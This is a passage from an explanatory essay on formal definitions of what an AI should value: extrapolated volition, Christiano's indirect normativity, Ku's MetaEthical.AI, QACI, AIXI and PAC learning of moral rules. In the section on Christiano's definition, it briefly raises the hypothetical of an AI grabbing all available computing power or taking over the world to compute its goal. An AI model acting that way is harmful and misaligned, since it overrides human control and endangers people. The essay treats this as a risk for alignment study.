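One reply is to simulate many paths of reflection and act only on what they have in common. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open wherever the extrapolation diverges. In an example from Arbital, almost everyone's extrapolated self would object to a machine that turns people into paperclips, but these selves might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should then stop the machine and not interfere with people's choice of toppings. Carlsmith expects that none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would want him to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats. If so, doing these things would be a mistake for him, even if those selves disagree about everything else.

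A program could test for such agreement by sampling. If 3,000 randomly chosen paths all lead to rejecting an act, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one path in a thousand leads to accepting it. This holds only for the collection of paths the program samples from, and only at the point where it cuts each path off. The program's designer has to decide which orders, moods and methods of reflection to include. The paths will agree on almost nothing if the designer includes every possible way of changing a mind, even brainwashing, but a very narrow collection will produce agreement because the designer has already excluded the disagreement.

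Doing nothing is not always neutral either. If half the paths of reflection lead to condemning factory farming and half lead to permitting it, an AI that does nothing allows it to continue.

Yudkowsky suggested that if the paths shared nothing, the AI could extrapolate further, then try one other order of evaluation, and then give up on the grounds that humanity doesn't seem to want anything. He insisted on a small search because a designer with many attempts could keep changing the definition until it gave the answer he liked. Three attempts seemed acceptable to him, and he calculated that they would give the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future.

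The Arbital article is less accepting of the conclusion that humanity wants nothing. It says that if a procedure finds no coherent sense in which people want to stay alive, its designers have probably defined extrapolation badly and should think again. This is good advice, but it relies on a moral judgement that the designers trust more than the procedure. The article also warns against trying a dozen definitions until one passes, because that one would probably still have flaws that the designers couldn't see.

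### Stopping without a signal

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested letting deliberation run until we expect it to have converged well enough. We would then need a reason to expect this.

No rule based only on the verdicts so far can always correctly judge whether the latest verdict is final, because someone searching a moral code for a contradiction may find one after any number of unchanged verdicts.

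The problem disappears if we know a rate of convergence. If the chance of any change after step n is at most 1/n, we can stop at step 100 and be 99% sure of the final verdict. Nobody knows such a rate for human values.

A long period without change is a poor substitute for a last step. Suppose each step has the same unknown chance of changing the person's mind, and we initially treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 1,000 steps without a change, the probability of a change at the next step is only about 0.1%. But the probability of at least one change in the next 1,000 steps is about 50%, and a change at some point is practically certain.

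The calculation comes out differently if we allow from the start that she may have settled for good. The probability that she has, after 1,000 steps without a change, depends heavily on where we began:

| Initial probability that she has settled | After 1,000 unchanged verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 10% | 99% |

So the same thousand verdicts can justify near certainty or none at all, depending on the initial probability. That probability has to come from knowledge of how people reflect, and there are no observations of anyone reflecting for a thousand years.

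A person who has to decide by Friday can act on her present verdict without knowing whether her reflection has converged. It is enough if she thinks that her reflection so far has improved the verdict, and that the harm from waiting would outweigh the likely benefit of more reflection. She should be more cautious if the act is hard to undo, so letting a species die out calls for more caution than closing a factory that she could later reopen.

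A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposes approaching ideal reflection in "baby steps". We start with a slightly improved version of our situation, perhaps one without the risk of extinction or destructive conflict, and let the people in it decide on the next improvement. The people at each stage therefore approve the next one. The commenter doesn't expect this to take us all the way to ideal reflection. After the obvious problems are solved, people still face hard questions about which idealizations are best, and even an early step can change the balance between someone's conflicting desires. Also, if each of 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the process, the chance that none of them does is only about 37%.

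Someone might avoid these difficulties by making the stopping point part of the definition, so that an act is right if she would approve of it after exactly 1,000 years of reflection. If the method is precise and takes finitely many steps, the verdict is computable. But if she would conclude in year 1,001 that her approval was a mistake, this definition implies that she would be wrong, because her approval in year 1,000 made the act right. A person who meant the 1,000 years only as a practical limit could accept the correction.

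### Whether long reflection would bring agreement

Yudkowsky expected reflection to remove much disagreement, since people often disagree because of factual errors or poor reasoning. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, because groups that hate each other want opposite things, while kind wishes tend to reinforce each other, because people who wish everyone well want much the same thing.

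In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that most people would probably not reach the same moral view even under good conditions. They expect advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. People would still start from different values and choose different ways of reflecting, so they could reach very different views without anyone making a factual or logical mistake.

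On this argument, moral agreement today is weak evidence that people will agree in the distant future, because a small difference in values can matter little now and a great deal later. People who think that only pleasure matters and people who think that only satisfied preferences matter both want better health care now, because health serves both goals. With enough technology, each side could produce lives that are ideal by its own standard and of little value by the other's.

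Forethought suggests that reflection may be partly a random walk. Suppose two people start together and each takes steps of length 1 in random directions. Their typical distance apart is about 14 after 100 steps and about 1,400 after a million. But if each person also moves 1% of the way back towards a common point before every step, their typical distance apart never exceeds about 10. Much therefore depends on whether reflection pulls people back in this way, and whether it pulls everyone towards the same point. The analogy doesn't settle this, and neither side of the debate has measured it.

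Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to doubt that any such pull would be precise enough. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which possible experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. If there are no objective moral facts, correcting errors and inconsistencies leaves such questions open. People must also choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give intuitions and how far to move from their starting point. The results of simulated reflective equilibrium likewise depended on the weights chosen. If there are objective moral facts, people are more likely to agree about them, but the truth may be so alien that they would rather not learn or act on it.

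The argument is stronger against some uses of extrapolated volition than against others. Moorhouse and MacAskill believe only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible, so in their view even a modest disagreement can lose most of the value at stake. People could fail to agree on the best future and still agree that nobody should starve. Yudkowsky hoped such limited agreement would be enough for what he called emergency first aid. A theory that identifies "right" with the endpoint of reflection needs much more agreement, because it has to cover the questions on which reflection diverges.

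Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade could sometimes make up for a lack of agreement. One group might turn the Milky Way into a pleasant ordinary utopia, while a smaller group of utilitarians filled the other reachable galaxies according to its own theory. Both groups could consider the result close to ideal. The bargain would depend on how much power each group had and on whether anyone could extract concessions through threats, so it would not show which view was right.

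When different lines of moral thought agree, their agreement may be evidence that they are correct. *On the Epistemic Significance of Convergence in Ethical Theory* (Kappel, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility for the major ethical theories, which appear to give the same practical advice in many situations. The strength of this evidence depends partly on whether the theories are independent. Suppose five theories each gave the right answer to 70% of yes-or-no questions, independently of each other, and "yes" and "no" were equally likely to be right. When all five agreed, their answer would be right about 99% of the time. If they agreed only because philosophers had adjusted all five to fit the same intuitions, the figure might be no higher than 70%.

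This reasoning assumes that there is a right answer independent of the agreement. Someone who defines the right answer as whatever reflection converges on can't count convergence as evidence in this way. On that definition, agreement between simulated paths is evidence only about where further paths would lead, and if the paths don't converge, there is no right answer.

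## Goals written as programs too large to run

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition leaves most of the reflection undescribed. A designer could remove the vagueness by writing the whole process as a program, with exact inputs and an exact stopping rule. The program would then define what is valuable even if no computer could run it. Paul Christiano wrote such a definition, based on a person who thinks with the help of an unlimited computer. June Ku wrote another, in which a program reads people's values from a complete model of their brains.

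### A person at an unlimited computer

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) gave what he believed was the first exact specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for telling a machine how to find out what is valuable instead of telling it directly.

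The definition has two parts. H is a mathematical description of a particular person's brain, which could be found by searching for a model that fits recordings of that brain. T is a simple program that represents a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The calculation gives the simulated person access to T. She can write programs, create a pleasant place to work, add simulated colleagues and think for millions of years. At the end she enters a number U, say between 0 and 1. The AI's only goal is to make U as large as possible.

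An AI can be asked to raise U, even though U's definition already fixes its value, because the AI's behaviour helps to determine that value. The simulated person can use T to simulate possible worlds, find those that contain the AI, and see what it does there. She can then enter a high number if the AI acts well and a low one if it acts badly. To make use of this, the AI needs a decision theory that treats its choice as settling the result of every calculation that simulates it.

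Since U is a single number, some program prints it, so U is computable in a trivial sense, but nobody has time to run the calculation that defines it. The calculation might also never end, if the simulated person accidentally starts a program that runs forever. In the discussion of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, Christiano's short announcement of the idea, he suggested a safeguard that would let her run anything that takes less than, say, a million years. But he ultimately wanted her to be able to run programs however long they take, which rules out a fixed limit. A commenter proposed giving T an instruction that solves the halting problem in one step. No computer has such an instruction, so the definition would no longer be a program.

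Other commenters doubted that the simulated person would enter the right number. To see what the AI does, she may have to simulate a world like ours, including its suffering, and one commenter thought no moral person would do that. Another pointed out that if people's real values are partly selfish, she may tell the AI to benefit her and her simulated colleagues instead of us. Christiano granted that someone who discovered she existed only in a hypothetical calculation might change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

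### Acting on a number nobody can calculate

We can sometimes know the result of a calculation that is too long to carry out. The number 7^(10^100) has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. But we know its last digit is 1, because the powers of 7 end in 7, 9, 3 and 1 in rotation, and 10^100 is a multiple of 4.

No such pattern determines U, but an AI could still have evidence about U. People who detest torture would probably still detest it after long reflection, so an AI that knows this can expect torture to lower U. It can then choose the act with the highest expected U.

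Suppose an AI can flood a valley to make a reservoir or leave the valley alone. It is sure that U will be 0.6 if it doesn't flood the valley. If it does, U will be 0.9 if the simulated person concludes that the water matters more than the village there, and 0.1 if she concludes the opposite. The AI considers these conclusions equally likely, so flooding has an expected value of 0.5 and the AI leaves the valley alone. If it could find out her conclusion first, its expected value would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. Interviewing the villagers would therefore be worthwhile if it answered the question and lowered U by less than 0.15.

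In a later variant, Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines the value of an action as how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI takes the action with the highest expected value. The designer doesn't have to settle in advance how the AI should form beliefs or weigh consequences, because the reflection includes these questions. Christiano adds that the reflection only needs to be as wise as the AI. If an action has consequences that the AI can't foresee, a wiser judge's opinion of them can't affect what the AI does.

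The value of information also creates a danger, because the AI cares only about U and so has a reason to gather as much computing power as it can and calculate U more accurately before doing anything else. In the discussion of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, one commenter worried that the AI might "eat the universe" to do this. Another replied that an AI clever enough to take over the world for the sake of U could also work out that it should do so without harming anyone. This second commenter was more worried that the AI would not manage to do anything at all.

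### Whether the AI's guesses would be any good

Christiano's argument assumed that an AI could carry out any reasoning about U that we can. Wei Dai objected with a thought experiment about a cryptographic hash, a code that is easy to compute from data but infeasible to reverse. In it, the designers replace the brain recordings in the definition of H with their hash, plus an instruction to search through all possible recordings until one matches. The definition still picks out the same person, so U is the same number. We still know that torture would probably lower U, because we know whose brain the designers recorded. But an AI that has only the formal definition can't infer this unless it can recover the recordings from the hash.

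Christiano replied that the AI could notice that people are good at predicting one another, then copy their methods or ask people directly. Dai doubted that the AI could form a usable model of a human with the computing power it would have at first. He also asked how we would answer the AI's questions, since we can't translate a word like "torture" into the terms of the definition.

Part of this worry has become less pressing. Current language models can predict what most people would say about torture because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. But U depends on what one person would conclude after perhaps millions of years at a computer unlike any real one, and no writing records that. The AI also has to connect what it knows about people with a formula that doesn't explicitly refer to them.

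About ten years later, Christiano wrote that his basic concern about the 2012 definition was that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract goal. He also worried that its deliberators are so unlike real people that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. His newer definition relies on questions about what people in the real world would want if their AI kept them safe, which should be easier for any AI capable of seeking power. These people can pass the decision on to their future selves, who can pass it on again. Dai pointed out that the chain might lead to people in a very unlikely future, and that even a powerful AI might have no reason to make good predictions about them. In response, Christiano proposed passing decisions only to people very similar to those who will actually exist.

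Vanessa Kosoy, whose random program made the button preference uncomputable, raised a more general problem. An exact prediction of a very long deliberation may be infeasible, and nobody has said what would make an approximate prediction valid without first specifying the goal in some other way. Christiano thought maximizing expected U already captures the right notion of approximation, but that rule doesn't determine which probabilities the AI should use to calculate the expectation. Logical induction provides some standards for beliefs about calculations too long to carry out, but those standards apply only in the long run.

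Good average accuracy is not enough either, because an AI that searches for the best act tends to favor acts it has overestimated. Suppose its estimate of U is exactly right for all but one act in a million, and it gives those rare acts an estimate of 1 when they would make U zero. If the AI considers ten million acts, it will overestimate about ten of them in this way. If no other act has an estimate as high as 1, the AI will choose one of those ten.

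Kosoy also doubts that an AI could learn to make good estimates of U, since it can never check one against the true value. She compares this to judging unproved mathematical statements. People practise on statements with short proofs or refutations, so they may judge other statements badly, and there is no reason to expect a short proof about the result of an immense deliberation. Christiano is less pessimistic. He thinks a person could do her best to maximize the result of a process she can't run, and would need to be highly effective only at shorter-term tasks, such as gathering resources, which she can practise. Gathering resources may keep her options open, but she eventually has to use the resources, and their value then depends on the estimate she could not check.

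### Replacing the definition with a predictor

Christiano also looked for a definition that a machine could partly carry out. *Implementing our considered judgment* begins with a person who has a few days to answer a question and can consult an oracle about any other question. The oracle gives the answer she would give to that question after the same process. Her considered judgement is therefore a function J from questions to answers such that, whenever she can consult J, her answers match J's.

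To find out whether White can force a win from some chess position, a person could ask an oracle about each position White can reach in one move. Answering those questions would require further questions, and so on until checkmate. The person could get perfect answers this way without looking at more than a few dozen positions herself.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if its answers can be partly random, but there may be several. If a chess position can recur and she forgets to allow for draws, "White wins" and "White does not win" may both be consistent answers, each supported only by itself. Christiano considers an answer that spreads by persuading anyone who reads it to give the same answer to whatever question they are working on. He is optimistic that careful checking would prevent this.

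To approximate J, the machine uses a program that predicts the next entry in a log of questions and answers. The machine normally answers a question with the program's prediction. In 1% of cases, the person also works through a training question, using the machine's predictions as her oracle, and the machine adds the question and her answer to the log. If the predictions are perfect, the machine's answers match her considered judgement.

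A predictor that gets 99.999% of training questions right may still be useless. If the training questions are random text, nearly all of them are gibberish, so the predictor could be wrong about every question that makes sense. Christiano proposes drawing the training questions from the predictor's own forecast of what people will ask the oracle, so that the predictor is trained on the kind of question it has to answer.

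The machine can compare its predictions with real answers, which the 2012 definition does not allow. But the person uses the machine's predictions to help produce those answers, so agreement between them shows only that the machine's answers support one another. Mistaken answers that support one another would produce the same agreement.

### Reading values from a brain

June Ku objects that simulating a whole person reproduces the person's biases along with their reasoning, and that the strange surroundings might slowly drive the person insane or turn them into someone else. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) introduces Ku's program, MetaEthical.AI, which is meant to isolate the standards by which a person judges their own choices and values, then work out what follows from those standards. Dai told Ku that he preferred Christiano's definition in one respect, because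 it assumes less about what morality is.

The program takes as input a complete low-level model of the world and the adult human brains in it. The model lists variables and how each depends on its direct causes, so the program can calculate what would happen if something changed one of them. Ku also assumes unlimited computation.

For each brain, the program first looks for a decision algorithm, which consists of beliefs, preferences, and rules for updating them and choosing acts. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* requires a translation from brain states to states of the algorithm. Running the brain for one step and then translating its state must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm for one step.

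Many algorithms may pass this test, so the program searches for one that compresses the description of the brain's workings as much as possible. It also favors algorithms that have coherent probabilities, choose acts that serve their preferences, and explain as much of the brain's activity as possible. Philosophers call this preference for sensible interpretations "charity". Without it, the program might classify someone who eats cake whenever she can as hating cake and always choosing badly.

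The next stage assigns meanings to the algorithm's symbols. The simplest symbols refer to the sensations that accompany them, and the others build on these through logical and causal relations. A symbol for water might mean "whatever causes these sensations", so a desire for water concerns something in the world, not just a brain state.

The program still has to idealize the person's values. People have what Ku calls higher-order preferences about what to value and how to decide. The program simulates every way the person could continue from now on. It gives more weight to continuations that are likely, that better satisfy her higher-order preferences, and that change her values as little as possible for unrelated reasons. It combines the continuations into one utility function for her, then combines everyone's utility functions into a compromise, which Ku compares to a centre of gravity.

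A commenter asked how the program could distinguish a bias from a taste. Ku answered that a change in someone's values is a distortion if it does not come from satisfying her own higher-order standards. This makes the distinction exact, but it depends on the decision algorithm, because a different algorithm may attribute different standards to her.

The compromise between people also depends on how the model divides up the possible outcomes, as another commenter noted. For example, suppose seven people use a simple points system to choose between a school, a park and a car park. Each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Five people rank the school first, then the park, then the car park. The other two rank the park first, then the car park, then the school. The school wins by 10 points to 9. But if the model treats a car park with a north entrance and one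 with a south entrance as separate outcomes, the park wins by 16 points to 15, even though nobody cares which entrance the car park has. Ku assumes that the model of the world comes with the right way of dividing up outcomes.

### Computable in principle

Ku wrote the program in setlX, a programming language based on set theory, and reported automated tests for about 42% of its procedures, mostly the easier ones. Code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. When a commenter doubted that anyone knew how to compute some of the procedures, Ku replied that only one quantity, Kolmogorov complexity, was uncomputable, and that "some finite approximation" could replace it. Ku said the rest should be computable, though its complexity may be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

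This description is fairly accurate. A brain with ten neurons that are each on or off has 1,024 states. If a decision algorithm has 32 states, there are 32^1,024 (about 10^1,541) possible translations from brain states to algorithm states. An exhaustive search has to check all of them. Adding an eleventh neuron squares this number. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the search also has to cover many different algorithms. A better method might skip most of the candidates, but nobody has proposed one that is close to practical.

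### The shortest description

The **Kolmogorov complexity** of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. A text of a million zeros has low complexity because a few lines of code can print it. The first million digits of π also have low complexity, although they look random. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of tosses. Fewer than one text in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the text itself.

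A program can search for short descriptions of a text by running all possible programs in parallel, a few steps at a time. Whenever one of them prints the text and stops, that program's length is an upper bound on the text's complexity. Suppose the text is a million bits long. The search can start with a program of slightly over a million bits that quotes the text. It may then find one of 600,000 bits and, years later, one of 3,000 bits. The bound never rises, and it eventually reaches the minimum. But some shorter programs may still be running, and there is no general way to determine whether one of them will later print the text and stop.

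No cleverer method avoids this problem. Suppose a program C of 10,000 bits could calculate the complexity of every text. We could then write a program that goes through all texts in order, uses C to find the first whose complexity is more than a million, and prints it. This program would need little more than 10,000 bits, yet it would print a text that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If C were longer, the same argument would work with a number larger than a million.

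The same reasoning applies if we use C to search for proofs about complexity. For any reliable set of axioms, there is a level of complexity that nearly all texts exceed, but the axioms can't prove that any particular text exceeds it. So a search can find a text's shortest program, but unless the text has low complexity, the search can never prove that the program is the shortest.

### When a shorter program turns up

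In Ku's program, the search for short descriptions helps to decide what a person values. Tomas smokes and often says he wants to give it up. According to algorithm A, he values his health but a habit keeps overriding his judgement. According to algorithm B, he values smoking and talks about giving up to please his family. Suppose A and B do equally well on all Ku's other criteria, so that compression decides between them. The search might go like this, with lengths in bits:

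| Length of search | Shortest description using A | Shortest description using B | Attributed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | 900 | 1,000 | Health |
| A year | 850 | 870 | Health |
| A thousand years | 850 | 840 | Smoking |

An AI that stopped searching after a year would help Tomas give up smoking, while one that searched for a thousand years would help him smoke, even though Tomas is the same in both cases. If one algorithm does have the shorter description, the verdict is computable in the limit, but nobody can tell when the search has reached it.

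Averaging over the candidates doesn't help much. The standard method halves a description's weight for every extra bit. After a year, A would have about a million times the weight of B, and after a thousand years, B would have about a thousand times the weight of A. Both averages would be nearly as one-sided as simply choosing A or B.

A designer could make the verdict computable by limiting the search to programs that finish within a fixed number of steps. But each limit defines a different theory, and two such theories can give different verdicts about Tomas. If the limit is only a practical compromise, the verdict can still be the opposite of the ideal one, however close the best length found is to the minimum. The coherence scores for the hospital ventilator had the same defect.

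The ideal verdict also depends on the programming language. A program in one language can run in another if we add an interpreter, so the choice of language changes a text's complexity by at most the length of an interpreter. That hardly matters for a text of a billion bits. But if the interpreter is 200 bits long, switching languages could reverse a difference of ten bits between A and B, and no fact about Tomas determines which language to use.

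In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) had already pointed out a different problem with using simplicity to define a person. If a deterministic universe has a short description, the best description of a person's behaviour may consist mostly of the description of the universe. The shortest program that reproduces a brain recording might then simulate the universe from the beginning and output what happens at one location. It would predict what the person actually does next, but it would contain no separate model of her that we could place in front of an unlimited computer. Ku's method avoids part of this problem because it starts with a model of the brain and requires the shorter description to be a decision algorithm.

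### The precedent of AIXI

Ku summarizes the project as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent, published by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. Like the project, it assumes unlimited computation and relies on the lengths of programs.

AIXI's beliefs come from **Solomonoff induction**, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It gives every program that could have produced the observations so far a weight of 2^−n, where n is the program's length in bits. Suppose only two programs fit the data, one of 10 bits that predicts a 1 and one of 15 bits that predicts a 0. The first has 32 times the weight of the second, so the probability of a 1 is 32/33, or about 97%. If the data come from a program of 1,000 bits, the squared errors of all the predictions add up to less than 350, however many predictions there are, so the method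 makes only a limited number of large errors. But it is uncomputable, because some programs run forever without producing the next bit and no general method can identify them all.

AIXI applies this weighting to all the environments it might be in, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter worked out how uncomputable each part is. Solomonoff's predictions are computable in the limit, but AIXI's choices are not. If two actions have exactly the same expected reward, a program's estimates for both may converge on that value while the action with the higher estimate keeps changing, so the program never settles on either one.

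Leike and Hutter also showed that an agent can be computable in the limit if it accepts any action that is at most ε worse than the best. It can keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by, say, ε/2. Once the estimates are accurate enough, it stops switching. This solves the problem of ties, but the agent may still have to act before its estimates are accurate enough.

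Hutter had earlier defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only decision programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program also estimates the reward it will earn. AIXItl keeps only programs for which it finds a proof, below some maximum length, that they never overestimate. It then follows the one with the highest estimate. Judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program it keeps. But it may discard an excellent program that has no short proof, and Hutter's result does not guarantee that it comes close to AIXI. It is also too slow to run, since each decision takes about t × 2^l steps, or t × 10^301 if l is 1,000.

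The precedent only partly supports Ku. An ε-optimal version of AIXI is a real approximation because AIXI receives its reward as a number, so ε measures a loss by the agent's own standard. MetaEthical.AI must first find the utility function by which to measure a loss. If its search stops ten bits short of the best description of Tomas, no formula can convert those ten bits into an amount of value lost, because the best description may give him a different utility function from the one the search found.

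AIXI also shows how much can depend on the choice of programming language. Leike and Hutter designed languages in which AIXI starts out almost certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will lead to zero reward forever. AIXI then keeps to that policy as long as it expects even a little reward from doing so, and so never gets evidence that its initial belief is false.

### Asking a question in another possible week

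Tamsin Leake developed a more recent definition, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), in 2022 and 2023. A researcher saves a file of distinctive data on a computer, works for a fixed period, such as a week, and saves an answer in a second file. The counterfactual answer is what the second file would have contained if the first had held a particular question instead of that data. The AI's goal is whatever utility function that counterfactual answer describes.

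QACI uses the files to locate the researcher, so it does not need a brain scan. To find the files, however, it has to search for their data in entire universes generated by programs, giving simpler programs more weight. It therefore depends on description lengths, as MetaEthical.AI does. If a shorter program turns up, the best match for the file may be in a different universe, perhaps in a simulation whose owner wants to influence the answer.

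Kosoy's question about approximate predictions also applies to QACI, although a week of work is much easier to predict than an immense deliberation. An AI could practise by predicting the answers that researchers write in real weeks. But a week is too short to work out what humanity should aim at, so Leake lets the researcher write a new question for another hypothetical week, which can lead to another in turn. After many hypothetical weeks, the question may concern ideas that no one has had yet, so the AI would have no real weeks of work on it to practise with.

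## Learning morality from examples

Christiano and Ku tried to define what is valuable precisely enough for a program to work it out. People learn to make moral judgements without such a definition. A child hears that one act was unkind and another was fair, and after enough examples she can judge acts that nobody has discussed with her. A machine might learn the same way and so acquire a moral theory that nobody can write down. That would depend on how many examples it needed and whose verdicts it learned from.

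### How many examples are enough

In 1984 Leslie Valiant published what became the standard definition of learning from examples. The learner sees cases drawn at random from some source, each labelled with the correct verdict, and uses them to pick a rule. The rule's error is the probability that it gives the wrong verdict on the next case from the same source. A learner is **probably approximately correct** (PAC) if, for every ε and δ above zero, there is a number of examples that, whatever the source, gives it a probability of at least 1 − δ of picking a rule with an error of at most ε. The definition allows a probability δ of failure because the learner may happen to see only untypical cases.

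Suppose we describe each act by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it breaks a promise or causes pain, and an act is wrong if it has at least one feature on a certain list. The learner isn't given the list, which could be any of 2^20. It can start with all 20 features and cross out each one that appears in a permissible example. The remaining list fits every example.

To find out how many examples it needs, take any rule with an error above ε. The probability that this rule fits m random examples is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If H is the set of candidate rules and |H| is their number, the probability that any bad rule fits all the examples is less than |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

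m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With 2^20 rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 370 examples are enough. The same formula gives these figures for other sets of rules:

| Candidate rules | Number of rules | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|
| Any feature on a list makes an act wrong | 2^20 | 370 |
| Any pattern in five of the features | 7 × 10^13 | 729 |
| Features have ranks, and the highest-ranked one present decides | 5 × 10^24 | 1,230 |
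| Any pattern in ten of the features | about 10^313 | 14,531 |
| Any pattern in all 20 features | 2^1,048,576 | 14.5 million |

The guarantee in the last row is useless because there are only 1,048,576 possible cases, and someone could label each of them once. A cleverer method would not help much. If every pattern of verdicts is equally likely, a learner can't use the cases it has seen to predict the others, so it gets about half of the unseen cases wrong. When all cases are equally common, it has to see about 90% of them to reduce its error to 5%, which takes about 2.4 million random draws.

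Stenseke explains the general result, the no-free-lunch theorem, with a forecaster who predicts sun or rain on three days. The three days have eight possible weather histories. Every forecasting method gets all three days right in exactly one history and all three wrong in exactly one, and its average accuracy over the eight is 50%. A learner can therefore succeed only by assuming something about the rule or the source before it sees any examples.

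### Must wrong acts have something in common?

This result bears on a dispute about moral particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on principles. Its best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, holds that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another. His example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* is someone who considerately wipes a torturer's brow, where being considerate does not make the act better, as it usually would.

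Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attacked particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They describe someone who judges an act wrong when she learns that it broke a promise, right when she learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again when she learns that many more people died as a result. Descriptive facts settle her verdict each time. The three argue that people learn words like "wrong" from a limited number of examples and can then apply them to new cases, which would be impossible if wrong acts had no descriptive pattern in common. The pattern may be a long disjunction, so that every wrong act has feature F1 or F2 or F3. Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012) sets out this argument in detail.

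The last row of the table supports part of this argument, since nobody could learn verdicts that varied from case to case without a pattern. But the other rows show that a pattern can have many exceptions and still be easy to learn. The promise example fits the third row if "costs many lives" outranks "saves a life", which outranks "breaks a promise". Even if the verdict depends on five features in a completely irregular way, and the learner doesn't know which five, 729 examples are enough.

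Jay Garfield objected that a pattern people can learn must be short and clear, yet nobody has managed to state one even for the word "game". Tsu adds that Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how people could learn a complicated pattern that they can't state. The formula partly answers this, because the number of examples needed depends on how many candidate rules there are, not on how long they are. If children were born ready to consider only 1,000 rules, 231 examples would be enough to pick a good one, however complicated the rules were.

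A child without such a head start who hears ten verdicts a day for ten years has 36,500 examples. With the same ε and δ, the formula guarantees success only if about 2,600 yes-or-no choices are enough to single out the rule, which is about as much information as 325 characters of computer text. So either people start with a good deal of moral knowledge or useful concepts, or their examples teach them more than bare verdicts would.

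Dancy regards how people learn from moral experience as the hardest objection of its kind. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), he denies that people can learn moral concepts from instances only if the instances are similar in a way that only his opponents can accept. He compares an experienced judge to a competent speaker who knows the many things "and" can do in a sentence, although these uses share no core meaning. Experience teaches the judge what a feature such as cruelty can contribute, so she knows what to look for in a new case, but it doesn't tell her what the feature must contribute there. Nate Jackson (2016) agrees that particularists need an account of moral education and suggests that they borrow from John Dewey's.

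If experience makes Dancy's judge more likely to be right about new cases, the old and new cases must share some statistical regularity. Dancy can accept this, because a statistical regularity is not a moral principle. The rule "keep your promises" could be wrong in 5% of cases and still be worth learning. Dancy's own counterexample, a promise not to keep your next three promises, would hardly affect the rule's error rate because such promises are rare.

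People's ability to learn moral terms refutes only an extreme particularism on which there is not even a rough pattern. It would prove more if competent people also judged bizarre cases correctly, but they disagree most about those cases. Tsu reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument and thinks it is still tenable that wrong acts have no descriptive feature in common.

### Which cases the errors fall on

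The PAC guarantee limits how often a learned rule is wrong, but not how serious its mistakes are or whom they affect. Suppose a hospital's program learns the rule "do what the patient asks". In its examples, 4% of patients are delirious, and doing what they ask is wrong. The rule's error is 4%, within the limit ε of 5%, but it is wrong about every delirious patient. The hospital could lower ε to 1%, but it would need about five times as many examples.

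The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same source as the examples. If the hospital moves the program to a ward where half the patients are delirious, its error rate rises to 50%. No number of examples from the old ward can guarantee a good result on a ward with kinds of patients that those examples don't include.

### Learning what no program can compute

The first section described a theory on which it is wrong to start any process that would run forever. No program can compute all of the theory's verdicts, but a program can learn to give the right verdict in most cases. Suppose a learner receives 90 processes drawn at random from some source, each correctly labelled "permissible" or "wrong". It runs each permissible process until the process stops, and records the longest running time. After that, it permits only processes that stop within that time. With 99% probability, this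 rule gives the wrong verdict on at most 5% of processes from the same source.

The learned rule is wrong only about processes that stop after a very long time. The probability that more than 5% of cases are processes slower than all those in the sample is at most 0.95^90, or just under 1%. An uncomputable theory can therefore be approximately learnable if somebody supplies correct labels, which no program can do in general.

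A single mistake in the labels ruins this method. If a process that never stops is mislabelled "permissible", the learner runs it forever. The learner should wait for a slow process and ignore a mislabelled one, but it cannot tell which it has while the process is still running.

A better program cannot fully solve this problem. *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025) explains that standard PAC theory treats a learner as a function, which need not be computable. Computable learning requires the learner to be an algorithm that always stops. In *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, Sterkenburg (2022) studied a set of rules that we can put in moral terms as "starting a process is permissible if it stops within s steps", with a different rule for each number s. Each rule is easy to compute, because a program only has to run the process for s steps.

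The set is also easy to learn if we ignore limits on computation. A set's **VC dimension**, the usual measure of how many examples are needed to learn it, is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Here it is 1, because for any two processes, no rule permits the slower one and forbids the faster one. A set of rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Yet Sterkenburg proved that no program that always stops can learn this set if the labels may contain mistakes and the learner has to do almost as well as the best rule in the set.

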